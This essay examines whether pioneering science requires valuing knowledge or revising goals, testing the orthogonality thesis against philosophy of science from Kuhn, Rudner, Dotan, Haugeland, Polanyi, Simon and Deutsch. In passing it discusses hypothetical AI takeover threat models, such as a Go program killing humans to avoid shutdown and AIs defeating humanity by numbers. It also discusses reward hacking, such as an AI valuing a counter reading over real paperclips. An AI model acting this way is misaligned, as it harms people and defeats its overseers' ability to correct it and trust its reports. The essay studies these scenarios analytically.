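# Does scientific discovery need values that a fixed-goal AI would lack?

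## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Scientific discovery involves choices that data alone rarely settle, such as which problem deserves ten years of work, or which of two theories to trust when both fit the measurements. Some philosophers and scientists hold that people make these choices well only because they care about knowledge in the right way. They argue that an AI with a single unchangeable goal would not care about knowledge at all, and so could never do pioneering science. Others reply that such an AI would investigate the world because it needs the answers to achieve its goal, just as a bridge builder studies metallurgy to build bridges. The dispute is part of a wider one over whether a very intelligent machine could have any goal, including a pointless or dangerous one.

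The usual example in that wider dispute is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits the example to a 2003 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose this AI already runs every wire factory on Earth. To make many more paperclips, it would need things that nobody yet knows how to make. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) mentions molecular manufacturing and self-copying space probes, and adds that a superintelligent agent might exploit "as-yet undiscovered physical phenomena". The paperclip maximizer may well have to find new physics, and the question is whether its lack of interest in physics would stop it.

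### Goals and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives money as an example of an instrumental goal, since people want it for what it buys (*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, 2024). The same activity can be a final goal for one person and an instrumental goal for another. The AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe one person who learns carpentry because they need a table and a neighbour who learns it because they enjoy it (*Orthogonality*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

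A fixed-goal AI is an AI whose final goal is given and does not change as it learns. Its instrumental goals may change all the time. The paperclip maximizer could take up metallurgy, then switch to quantum field theory for a century, without any change to its final goal.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He says "more or less" because there are some fairly minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom does not infer from it that engineers would find every combination equally easy to build.

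Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument for the orthogonality thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2025. He imagines aliens offering us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore use the same reasoning. Yudkowsky distinguishes the weak thesis that some such agent is possible from the strong thesis that it need be no more convoluted or less capable than an agent working for pay.

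The difference between the strong and weak forms matters for science because a critic can argue either that a fixed-goal AI could not do pioneering science at all, or that it would do it worse than an AI that loved knowledge. The second argument, if true, would refute the strong form but not the weak one.

The bribe thought experiment is also less persuasive for physics than for factory work. A physicist who takes the aliens' money still has whatever curiosity and taste she had before. If those make her good at physics, the thought experiment does not show that an agent could be good at it without them.

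Some still reject the thesis outright. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because intelligence produced by evolution is "inherently value-laden", since a creature's needs shape what it learns. That seems right about organisms, but it is not clear that it undermines Bostrom's view, because an animal that learns whatever helps it survive looks a lot like an agent that learns in order to achieve a given goal.

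### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more careful objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but object to an argument built on it. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens human survival. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but they find no reading that makes both true.

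If intelligence is skill at reaching a given goal, a chess program is highly intelligent, but it is not dangerous because it represents nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to infer that it runs on a computer, that the computer needs electricity, and that people control the supply. Müller and Cannon describe this as widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes.

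Intelligence can also mean whatever humans have, only more of it. Humans can look beyond a problem as it was given to them, and they sometimes ask whether their goals are worth having and change them. An AI with general intelligence in this sense should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that it would keep a silly goal.

So an intelligence narrow enough to be combined with any goal seems too narrow to be dangerous, and one broad enough to be dangerous seems able to question its goal. Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, hugely improved Go program. On the standard picture, the program can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it apparently cannot work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They write that the line between the thoughts it can and cannot have "seems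 to be arbitrary". They allow that there may be a continuum of kinds of intelligence, with a workable middle between narrow and broad, and that they "could well be wrong somewhere".

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and that an AI would judge a proposed change of goal by the goal it already had. Müller and Cannon's own example helps his case. Their general may withdraw from a battle in order to win the war. She looks beyond the battle, but she never doubts that the war is worth winning. Being able to rethink a problem does not obviously make someone likely to rethink their ultimate goals.

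Still, it might in more extreme cases, which do occur in science. A physicist who replaces one theory of matter with another changes the frame far more drastically than any general does.

### Why science is the test case

People who fear an AI takeover mostly assume that the AI makes discoveries. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect much of a superhuman AI's power to come from advancing science and technology, and they suggest machines as small as those inside living cells as a likely frontier. If a fixed-goal AI could not do original science, it could not gain power this way.

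AIs would still have other routes to defeating humanity. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a scenario in which AIs no cleverer than people win by numbers. By the estimates Karnofsky uses, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies would still do research, for example on weapons and cheaper computing, but it could be the kind that skilled humans already do. A competent but unoriginal fixed-goal AI would fit this scenario.

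Science is a better test of the orthogonality thesis than morality, the subject of most of the debate so far. According to Dung, a refutation would have to show that having certain final goals is a precondition for having, or learning, certain problem-solving abilities. Arguments that a superintelligence would have to be moral do not show this, because an AI might give excellent answers to ethical questions without caring about them. The claim that the ability to do pioneering science requires a particular kind of final goal, or the freedom to revise one, does have the required form.

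Dung thinks current practice suggests the opposite. Most leading AI systems go through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much of a specified reward as it can, and engineers can train programs to excel at earning almost any reward. Some video-game programs have learned to move in circles forever because doing so earned points. But Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks, and original research is among the hardest of these.

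### What "evaluative" can mean

Much of the disagreement turns on the statement that science is evaluative, which can mean at least three things.

Evaluation can mean ranking options by how well they serve a given goal. Suppose a paperclip-maximizing AI can afford either a better electron microscope or a larger particle accelerator. It has to evaluate which would be more likely to lead to more paperclips. This may be very difficult, but it doesn't require the AI to care about microscopes for their own sake. A choice between theories could work the same way, if simpler theories tend to predict better or be easier to use.

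It can also mean valuing knowledge for its own sake. If an astronomer wants to know what lies inside a black hole even though the answer will never be useful to anyone, knowledge is one of her final goals. Bostrom includes "scientific curiosity" in a list of final values that a superintelligence need not share. He expects agents to want many kinds of information as a means to their goals, but he sees no general reason for them to seek knowledge that is useless to them.

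It can also mean judging final ends, that is, asking whether one's ultimate goal is worth pursuing, as Müller and Cannon think a truly general Go player would.

A fixed-goal AI can rank means to its goal, so it faces a problem only if discovery also requires valuing knowledge for its own sake or judging final ends. If scientists must value knowledge for its own sake, a pure paperclip maximizer fails, but an AI whose fixed goal included both paperclips and knowledge would pass. Only a need to judge final ends would count against every fixed-goal AI. The fact that scientists routinely make value judgements does not by itself support the claim that discovery has either of these requirements.

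Yudkowsky answers the worry about valuing knowledge by arguing that an AI that understood the usefulness of research at least as well as we do would study electromagnetism to make paperclips. Anyone who says it would study only paperclips is claiming to know a better way of making them than the AI does. This argument holds for an AI that already has that understanding. A critic can accept it and still doubt that an agent could learn which odd, useless-looking questions are worth studying without first being drawn to such questions.

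### Acting curious, being driven, and caring

Curiosity also has several meanings, and Soares distinguishes three of them in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. The first is curious behaviour, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until an explanation turns up. The second is the curiosity drive, which evolution used to produce that behaviour in humans. The third is curiosity as an end, something people enjoy and would want to keep even if it weren't useful. Soares grants that a capable AI will probably need the behaviour, but denies that this means it will care about curiosity as an end. He compares this to survival. An AI can avoid walking in front of trucks because being hit would stop it from fetching the coffee, without fearing death.

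*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same supplement, proposes that the value of information could produce the behaviour without the drive. The value of information is how much an agent expects to gain, by its own goal, from learning something before it acts. One objection is that some knowledge proves useful in ways nobody could have estimated, as when an odd-looking patch of dirt turns out to hide treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a dispassionate mind could study past cases of lucky curiosity and form a policy from them, such as always looking into strange squawks in the bathroom and digging up discoloured ground when digging takes little effort. Such a policy would be a learned heuristic, a rule of thumb from experience that stands in for a calculation too demanding to make.

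They do not insist that real AIs will work like this, and they concede that language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. A commenter on Soares's post argues that a superintelligence could perhaps plan its way to curious behaviour, but something has to get it to that level, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way for a learning system to improve. This fits Dung's wording, which covers learning an ability as well as having it. An AI may well need a drive while it is learning and be able to discard it later.

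### Three versions of the claim, and what could count as evidence

The claim that a fixed-goal AI could not do pioneering science comes in three versions. The first rests on epistemic values, the standards by which scientists judge theories, such as accuracy, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. The argument is that if no rule fixes how much scope to give up for simplicity, scientists have to care about these values and cannot merely apply them. The second rests on problem choice. The worry is that research taste (skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results where no rule settles the choice) might require the freedom to set one's own aims. The third rests on intrinsic curiosity, wanting to find things out whether or not the answer is useful.

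Philosophical argument bears mostly on epistemic values and problem choice. It can show that data and logic do not settle a decision. That alone does not show that making the decision well requires valuing knowledge for its own sake or being able to revise one's final ends, since a learned heuristic might be enough. The mathematics of information value can show that an ideal agent gains by investigating, whatever its goal, but no real agent can do the full calculation.

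Studies of human scientists can show whether the more curious ones discover more, but not whether a mind built differently would need curiosity too. Experiments with exploring programs get closer to answering that, because an engineer can switch a reward for novelty on and off and compare what the program finds. If the program found more with the reward on, that would be evidence that curious behaviour helps, or at most that a drive does. It wouldn't show that discovery needs curiosity as a value, since the engineer may have added the reward only to make a better robot.

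Tests of research taste in AI models, and the discoveries AI systems made in 2025 and 2026, are the most direct evidence on the claim that a fixed-goal AI could not do pioneering science. One clear example would refute the claim, but a clear example is hard to get. Developers train language models on an enormous quantity of human writing, including scientists' writing, so a model that shows good taste may also have picked up some of the values behind it. Dung notes that it is harder to say what would count as the final goal of a system not produced by reinforcement learning. And when a person chose the problem, a model's success in solving it is little evidence that the model could have found a problem worth solving.

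## Philosophical arguments that judging theories requires values

Philosophers of science often contrast epistemic values, which are supposed to help pick out true theories, with non-epistemic values, such as public health or profit. Under the value-free ideal, a traditional position, non-epistemic values may influence which questions scientists study but not which answers they believe. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, report that philosophers now widely regard the ideal as untenable, though some have recently tried to revive a form of it.

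A fixed-goal AI such as a paperclip maximizer already has a non-epistemic value, which everything it does serves. An argument that judging theories requires values therefore counts against such an AI only if it shows that judging theories takes more than ranking options by a given goal. Four well-known arguments come close enough to showing this to be worth checking.

### Kuhn's five criteria

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five characteristics of a good scientific theory. It should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing observations. It should be consistent with itself and with accepted theories in neighbouring fields. It should have broad scope, explaining much more than its inventor designed it to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated. It should be fruitful, leading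 scientists to new phenomena or to connections they had missed. Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria but can still reasonably disagree about theories, because the criteria are imprecise and often conflict.

His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the Sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on how simplicity was measured. Calculating where Mars would be on a given night took about as much work in either system. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motions,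 such as why they sometimes seem to go backwards, while Ptolemy needed two.

Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favor different theories on different facts. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly addressed. But of the two, only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who cared only about accuracy still had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

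Kuhn concluded that his criteria function "not as rules, which determine choice, but values, which influence it". The philosopher of science John Norton quotes this line in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*. He agrees that scientists use such criteria but thinks "values" is the wrong word. He argues that we want what we value for its own sake, whereas scientists look for simple theories because they hope simplicity will bring them closer to the truth. We are also fairly free to choose our values, but a community that chose to judge theories by reading entrails would end up with bad theories, because nobody gets to choose which criteria work.

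Norton thinks a criterion like simplicity stands in for background facts about the subject, and that those facts are the real reason to prefer a theory. In Ptolemy's system, for example, several planets wobble in step with one another only by coincidence. Copernicus could explain all the wobbles at once, as the effect of watching from an Earth that goes round the Sun every year. His system was also easier to prove wrong, because the apparent motion of one planet fixes how the Earth must be moving, and the Earth's motion then has to show up in the apparent motions of all the others. Someone who preferred Copernicus for these reasons was responding to evidence, even if the system's elegance was what first attracted them.

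If Norton is right, scientists choose a theory by ranking means to an end. He takes that end to be truth, but the same reasoning applies if the end is making paperclips and truth is a means to it. Even if Norton is wrong about the word "values", Kuhn's cases show only that scientists weigh criteria differently, which they could do without wanting knowledge for its own sake, let alone questioning their final ends.

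Norton's account is less helpful at the frontier of science, where nobody knows the background facts yet. In 1543, no one could have shown that this sort of harmony was a reliable guide to the heavens. Scientists had to choose a theory without knowing this, and it helped that they did not all choose the same one. Kuhn points out that Copernicus's work might have been forgotten if Kepler or someone else had not found reasons other than accuracy for preferring it. But a single agent can also pursue several theories at once. For example, a fixed-goal AI could put a tenth of its computing power into a theory it thought was probably wrong.

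*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains that the philosopher Samir Okasha has made a stronger claim than Kuhn's, that the criteria cannot determine the choice of theory at all. Okasha treats the criteria like voters and applies Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so each theory loses to another by majority vote. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, including that no single voter always gets its way.

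But the theorem covers only methods that rely solely on how the options are ranked. It does not apply to an agent that can say how much more accurate theory A is than theory B, and how much that is worth compared with a given gain in simplicity. A final goal helps here because it provides a common unit. A paperclip maximizer can estimate how many paperclips it would lose through a theory's errors, and how many through the extra computing time a complicated theory needs.

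A better worry is that a fixed-goal AI would settle for theories that predict well enough for its purposes, whether or not they are true. Andreas Osiander, who saw Copernicus's book through the press, slipped in a preface saying that its hypotheses did not have to be true as long as they gave a reliable basis for calculation. An AI that needed only the positions of the planets could have taken the same attitude, and would have had no reason to abandon Ptolemy. But an AI with the goal of mining iron on Mars would have needed to know which bodies actually orbit which. The more varied the things a goal might require, the more an agent gains from theories that still hold in situations nobody has tried. Making as many paperclips as possible could require almost anything, so an AI with that goal would gain a lot from such theories.

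### Rudner and the cost of being wrong

Scientists also have to decide when the evidence for a theory is good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. If the hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison, we want to be very sure. If it is that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, we can be less sure. Before the Manhattan Project scientists set off the first atomic bomb, they had to be sure enough that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered how sure that was, and why they thought it was enough.

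It is easy to work out how sure an agent should be. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Let L1 be the loss from accepting it if it is false, and L2 the loss from rejecting it if it is true. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L1 if the agent accepts the hypothesis and p × L2 if the agent rejects it. So accepting is better when

(1 − p) × L1 < p × L2.

Adding p × L1 to both sides gives L1 < p × (L1 + L2), and therefore

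p > L1 / (L1 + L2).

If wrongly accepting the hypothesis has a loss of 99 and wrongly rejecting it has a loss of 1, the agent should accept it only when its probability is above 0.99. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so the choice of unit doesn't matter.

Rudner was thinking of losses that matter ethically, such as deaths, but the algebra works for any loss. Suppose a paperclip maximizer is considering whether a new alloy can withstand the heat of its furnaces. If it relines the furnaces with the alloy and the alloy melts, it will make 99 million fewer paperclips than if it had left them alone. If it leaves them alone and the alloy would have worked, it misses out on 1 million. It should reline them only if it is more than 99% sure the alloy will work. An AI that wanted to cure malaria would use the same formula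 with its own losses, because the formula requires only a goal that specifies how much better one outcome is than another.

The formula gives no threshold when neither mistake would matter, because it then divides zero by zero. For example, if the age of some distant galaxy makes no difference to the number of paperclips there will ever be, a paperclip maximizer has no reason to accept or reject any hypothesis about it. Either mistake would still matter to an astronomer who just wants to know the age. So a final goal provides a threshold for every hypothesis that bears on it, but it is hard to tell in advance which hypotheses those are.

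The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses and that their job is to say how probable they are. He imagined a doctor deciding whether to give a child polio vaccine from a batch that might contain active virus, and a vet deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose giving out bad vaccine is 99 times as bad as withholding good vaccine in the child's case, and 4 times as bad in the monkey's. The doctor then needs a probability above 0.99 that the batch is safe, and the vet needs one above 0.8. If the actual probability is 0.95, a scientist who accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe would lead the doctor to use vaccine that is too risky for the child. A scientist who rejects it would lead the vet to withhold vaccine that is safe enough for the monkey. It would be better to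 tell them both that the probability is 0.95. Jeffrey thought this applied even more clearly to scientific laws, which people rely on in many different decisions.

Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95. Jeffrey answered that scientists do not need to accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, which he did not have, and it did not look much like real science. For example, textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are. More recently, Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they cannot in practice avoid value judgements when they report their results.

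Norton largely sides with Jeffrey. He thinks Rudner showed only that scientists make ethical judgements as members of society. Physicists who conclude that electrons have spin one-half are not weighing human lives. When Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913, he could not have demanded stronger evidence for it because it might one day lead to nuclear weapons.

Much of this dispute is about how to divide the work between scientists and the people they serve. A fixed-goal AI doing its own research has no such division, because it also acts on the results. It can store a probability of 0.95 for a hypothesis and apply a new threshold each time it makes a decision. If Rudner is right that science involves value judgements, the AI's goal supplies them, whereas on Jeffrey's view it needs none until it acts.

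Bohr's problem remains, though, because the AI can't estimate the losses from uses it hasn't thought of. Human scientists often rely on a convention instead. For example, particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if a fluke would produce a signal that strong less than about once in 3 million tries. One reason for this caution is that a false discovery could waste years of other people's work. An AI that expected to build on its own results would have the same reason to be careful.

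Rudner's argument therefore shows that accepting a hypothesis involves ranking options by a goal. He also concluded that science needs a "science of ethics" to determine which value judgements scientists ought to make, which would require judging final ends. His argument does not support this second conclusion, because the formula works just as well when the losses come from a goal that nobody ought to have.

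### Dotan and the no-free-lunch theorem

Jeffrey assumes that scientists can at least say which hypotheses are more probable. In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) argues that even this takes non-epistemic values. Her argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that all programs that learn general rules from data do equally well on average across all possible data.

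For example, suppose four boxes each contain a red or a black ball, and we open two and find red both times. The other two could hold red and red, red and black, black and red, or black and black. Someone who expects more of the same and guesses red for both will get two, one, one or no guesses right, respectively, an average of one. Someone who expects a change and guesses black for both will also average one, as will someone who tosses a coin.

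In the 2018 conference abstract *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan describes epistemic values as rules of thumb that people presume will make them more likely to choose a true theory. Learning programs are procedures for choosing theories, and by the theorem, all such procedures do equally well on average, so a preference for simple theories is no better than guessing. Something else has to justify the choice, and Dotan thinks non-epistemic values are the natural candidate. The argument is not limited to areas of science with obvious practical consequences, as Rudner's examples are. It also does not depend on human weaknesses, so it should apply to an AI.

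The weak point is the average, which gives every possible arrangement of the boxes the same weight. That amounts to assuming that we can learn nothing about the unopened boxes from the ones we have opened, so it is no surprise that no method of learning does well.

Giving every possibility equal weight still involves an assumption, because the results depend on how we describe the possibilities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and all lengths are equally likely, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the next cube's sides are 1 centimetre or less. Those same cubes have faces with an area of 1 square centimetre or less, out of a possible 4, so if all areas are equally likely, the chance is 1 in 4. If all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1 in 8.

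Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, also deny that the theorem makes all hypotheses equally error-prone on average. They add the example of a robot scientist, described by Ross King and colleagues in 2004, that could propose hypotheses, design and carry out experiments to test them, and interpret the results. Sikorski and Liu argue that only epistemic values play a part in how such systems construct and test hypotheses.

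One might answer that the values came in earlier, when people designed the robot. Sterkenburg takes a middle position in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025). He thinks that some arguments from the limits of data to the need for values are too quick, but that people who design learning programs cannot avoid non-epistemic judgements in practice. One of his examples, from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, is a program that recognizes human shapes. We would accept more mistakes from it if it turned on office lights than if it kept a self-driving car from hitting people. This is Rudner's point about how serious a mistake would be, and engineers can take it into account before the program runs.

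Even if Dotan's argument worked, it would show only that judging theories requires some value other than truth. A paperclip maximizer has such a value, so the argument would not show that a fixed-goal AI can't judge theories. But I doubt that just any goal would be enough for judging them.

If the past were no guide to the future, neither wanting paperclips nor wanting knowledge would help an AI work out which theory of metals it could use to make paperclips. A learner needs a tendency to expect some patterns more than others, and a world that happens to fit those expectations. Having such a tendency is not evaluation in any of the three senses. Evolution presumably gave one to humans, and engineers could give one to an AI with any goal.

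### Haugeland and Smith on caring about the truth

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, but in *Having Thought* (1998) he developed a similar idea about science. A thermometer can be wrong, but it has nothing at stake in being right. Someone who makes a judgement has to hold herself to getting it right, and Haugeland thought that objective judgement was impossible without this commitment.

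The commitment matters most when scientists observe something that their theory rules out. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They checked their equipment and found faults, including a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Mercury's orbit also conflicted with accepted theory, shifting slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity allows. Nineteenth-century astronomers searched for an unseen planet that could explain the shift, but there wasn't one, and the discrepancy went away only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory. On Haugeland's view, a scientist has to be stubborn enough to stand by a theory when the first odd result comes in, and honest enough to give it up if the trouble persists. Both take effort, and someone who did not care would have no reason to make it.

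In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland's work. He called what present-day computers do "reckoning" and contrasted it with "judgment", which requires a commitment to the world itself and not just to one's representations of it.

The commitment may not have to be to truth for its own sake. In one of Jeffrey's examples, a skater is deciding whether to trust the ice on a lake. If she trusts it and it holds, she gets an afternoon's skating, and if it breaks, she gets a soaking. She may have no interest in ice itself, but she cares whether it is actually thick enough or only looks it. A paperclip maximizer has the same kind of reason to care about the truth about its furnaces. If a sensor gives a temperature that the AI's physics rules out, either the sensor is broken or the physics is wrong, and either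 fault could mean fewer paperclips.

Unlike the skater, who loses interest in ice when she goes home, a scientist is supposed to stay interested. The unexplained part of Mercury's motion was about a hundredth of a degree per century, and no engineer of the time had any use for it. Yet it was a clue to general relativity, which satellite navigation now has to take into account. An AI with only a practical stake in being right might have ignored it, or might have learned a heuristic of investigating small discrepancies in well-tested theories.

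How much this matters in practice also depends on what the AI's goal is about. Suppose an AI wants a high reading on a paperclip counter and does not care about the paperclips themselves. It has no reason to mind if the counter reads too high, even though how many paperclips there are is the question its designers most wanted it to answer correctly. It would still need accurate beliefs about how the counter works and who might come to fix it.

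Haugeland would probably have said that a stake like the skater's is too shallow, because he thought of a scientist's commitment as something like a way of life. If he was right, judging theories requires valuing truth for its own sake. It still does not require judging final ends, since giving up a theory is not the same as giving up a goal. But then the argument is partly about what counts as judgement. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could check its instruments, stand by good theories, drop bad ones and arrive at the same physics, even if we did not call what it did judgement.

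Smith's doubt about present-day computers also applies beyond fixed-goal AI. If these computers do not care about anything, they have no final goals, and an AI designed to love knowledge would have the same problem as one designed to make paperclips.

To show that a practical stake is not enough for good science, a critic would need cases where it leads to different research than a love of truth would. Such cases are more likely when scientists choose what to investigate than when they judge an existing theory.

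## Philosophical arguments that finding problems requires free choice of aims

Scientists can judge theories by comparing them with one another and with the data, but they have less information to guide them when they choose a problem. They do not know what the answer will be, how long it will take to find, or whether there is one. Some thinkers conclude that only a mind that loves science, or is free to change its own objectives, could choose well.

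### Polanyi on intellectual passions

When Johannes Kepler discovered his third law of planetary motion, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, he announced that he would indulge his "sacred fury". In *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research*, a passage from his book *Personal Knowledge*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1958) treated this as both an expression of feeling and a claim, which could be right or wrong, that the law was of great interest to science.

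Only a tiny fraction of the facts we could find out are of interest to science. Someone could count the pebbles on every beach in England, and all the counts would be true. Polanyi argued that scientists pick out the few facts worth having by a sense of beauty, which nobody can define dispassionately, and that without it inquiry would spread into "a desert of trivialities". He thought they also use this sense to decide which ideas to keep despite some apparently contrary evidence, and which to dismiss despite some supporting evidence.

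Passion also keeps a search going when nobody can yet say what it will find. Polanyi (1957), in *Problem Solving*, called a problem "an intellectual desire". Someone who has mislaid a fountain pen knows what she is looking for, but someone doing a crossword has only clues to a word she has not thought of yet. A scientist is like the crossword solver, except that no setter knows the answer. She keeps going because she is obsessed with the problem (Pavlov told his pupils to breakfast with their problem and go to bed with it) and because she feels she is getting closer, as when a name is on the tip of one's tongue.

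Polanyi later connected this with a paradox from Plato's *Meno*. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't, you can't expect to find it. His solution was that we have tacit knowledge, which we cannot put into words. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) argues that his version of the paradox can be answered without relying on tacit knowledge. One simple answer is that we can often recognize a solution without knowing it in advance. Few people know the square root of 1,369 offhand, but anyone can check that it is 37. A paperclip maximizer looking for a more efficient way to extract iron would not know the process in advance, but it could tell when it had found one.

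Polanyi also held that no procedure that follows definite rules can make a discovery, because a discoverer has to leap across a "logical gap". If he was right, no computer program could discover anything, whether or not its goals were fixed.

Polanyi's best examples of absorbed problem-solving are chimpanzees that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied. One wanted some bananas outside its cage. It tried to break a board off a crate, poked at the bananas with a straw, then gave up and played with another chimpanzee for about ten minutes. When a shout distracted it from the game, it saw a stick on the roof of the cage and went for it at once. Polanyi took this to show that the chimpanzee had kept the problem alive at the back of its mind. But it did so because it wanted the bananas, so wanting an answer as a means to something else can evidently sustain a search through a break of about ten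 minutes.

Even Polanyi's account of how scientists choose problems would fit a fixed-goal AI. Scientists have to estimate whether a problem is soluble, whether they are good enough to solve it, and whether the solution would be worth the talent, labour and money. He says they make these estimates quite reliably without being able to say how. This suggests that people learn the skill by practice, as he says students learn mathematics, but an AI might learn it that way too.

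An AI with a final goal such as making paperclips would also avoid trivial facts, like the number of pebbles on a beach, because they rarely affect its goal. The worry is that it would miss Kepler's law too, just as it might have ignored the oddity in Mercury's orbit. The law had no obvious practical use when Kepler published it in 1619, and Newton did not derive it from his theory of gravity until nearly seventy years later. If Kepler's love of harmony led him to the law, a sense of beauty can lead people to important facts long before anyone can see why they matter.

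### Finding one problem while solving another

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, thought finding problems was much less mysterious. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he compares it to noticing gold while picking wildflowers, because people find new problems when something surprises them while they are solving old ones.

Simon's own main problem came from a student project in 1935. A professor had him study how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, where two departments kept arguing over how to divide spending between maintenance and activity leaders. Simon had learned in economics that they should split the money so that the last dollar spent on each did equal good. Nobody seemed to be doing this, and he couldn't see how anyone could. So he began to ask how people make decisions when they cannot work out which option is best. Fifty-two years later he wrote that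 he had never had to find another problem, because this one kept leading to smaller ones, such as how people choose chess moves.

On this account, finding a new problem requires an old problem, some expectations, and a disposition to investigate when the expectations fail. None of these requires a particular final goal. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni wrote a program called KEKADA that simulated Hans Krebs's research on how the body makes urea. The program looked for an explanation when a result violated its expectations. Simon admitted that he and Kulkarni had not worked out what else KEKADA would need to repeat Simon's own discovery in Milwaukee.

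The same paper contains an example that fits Polanyi's argument better. Possibly as early as 1936, Simon noticed a strange pattern in word counts. The second most common word in a book occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third most common about a third as often, and so on. The populations of American cities follow the same rule. The pattern had no bearing on playground budgets, but it bothered him like "a recurring itch" until he found an explanation in 1954.

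A fixed-goal AI could learn to investigate striking patterns. But to learn from experience that this is worthwhile, it would need a record of patterns that turned out to be useful, and the existing record is largely the work of people who felt an urge to investigate them.

### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more direct case against fixed goals. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he distinguishes present-day AI from artificial general intelligence, by which he means a program that could create new explanations as people do. He thinks such a program would have to choose its own objectives.

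1. New explanations come from conjecture, which criticism then improves. Updating probabilities on the evidence can only help us choose among explanations that someone has already thought of.
2. The objectives of the search are conjectures too, "created as part of the search and continually modified and improved".
3. A mind held to a preset objective cannot revise that objective or consider ideas that it rules out.
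4. Solving an unforeseen problem sometimes takes a new objective, or an idea that the old objective ruled out.
5. So a mind held to a preset objective will be bad at solving unforeseen problems.

Deutsch illustrates this with chess programs. He says that every improvement in them since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from narrowing their search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A person can decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or can invent a new game. A chess program cannot have such ideas, because its designers have excluded them.

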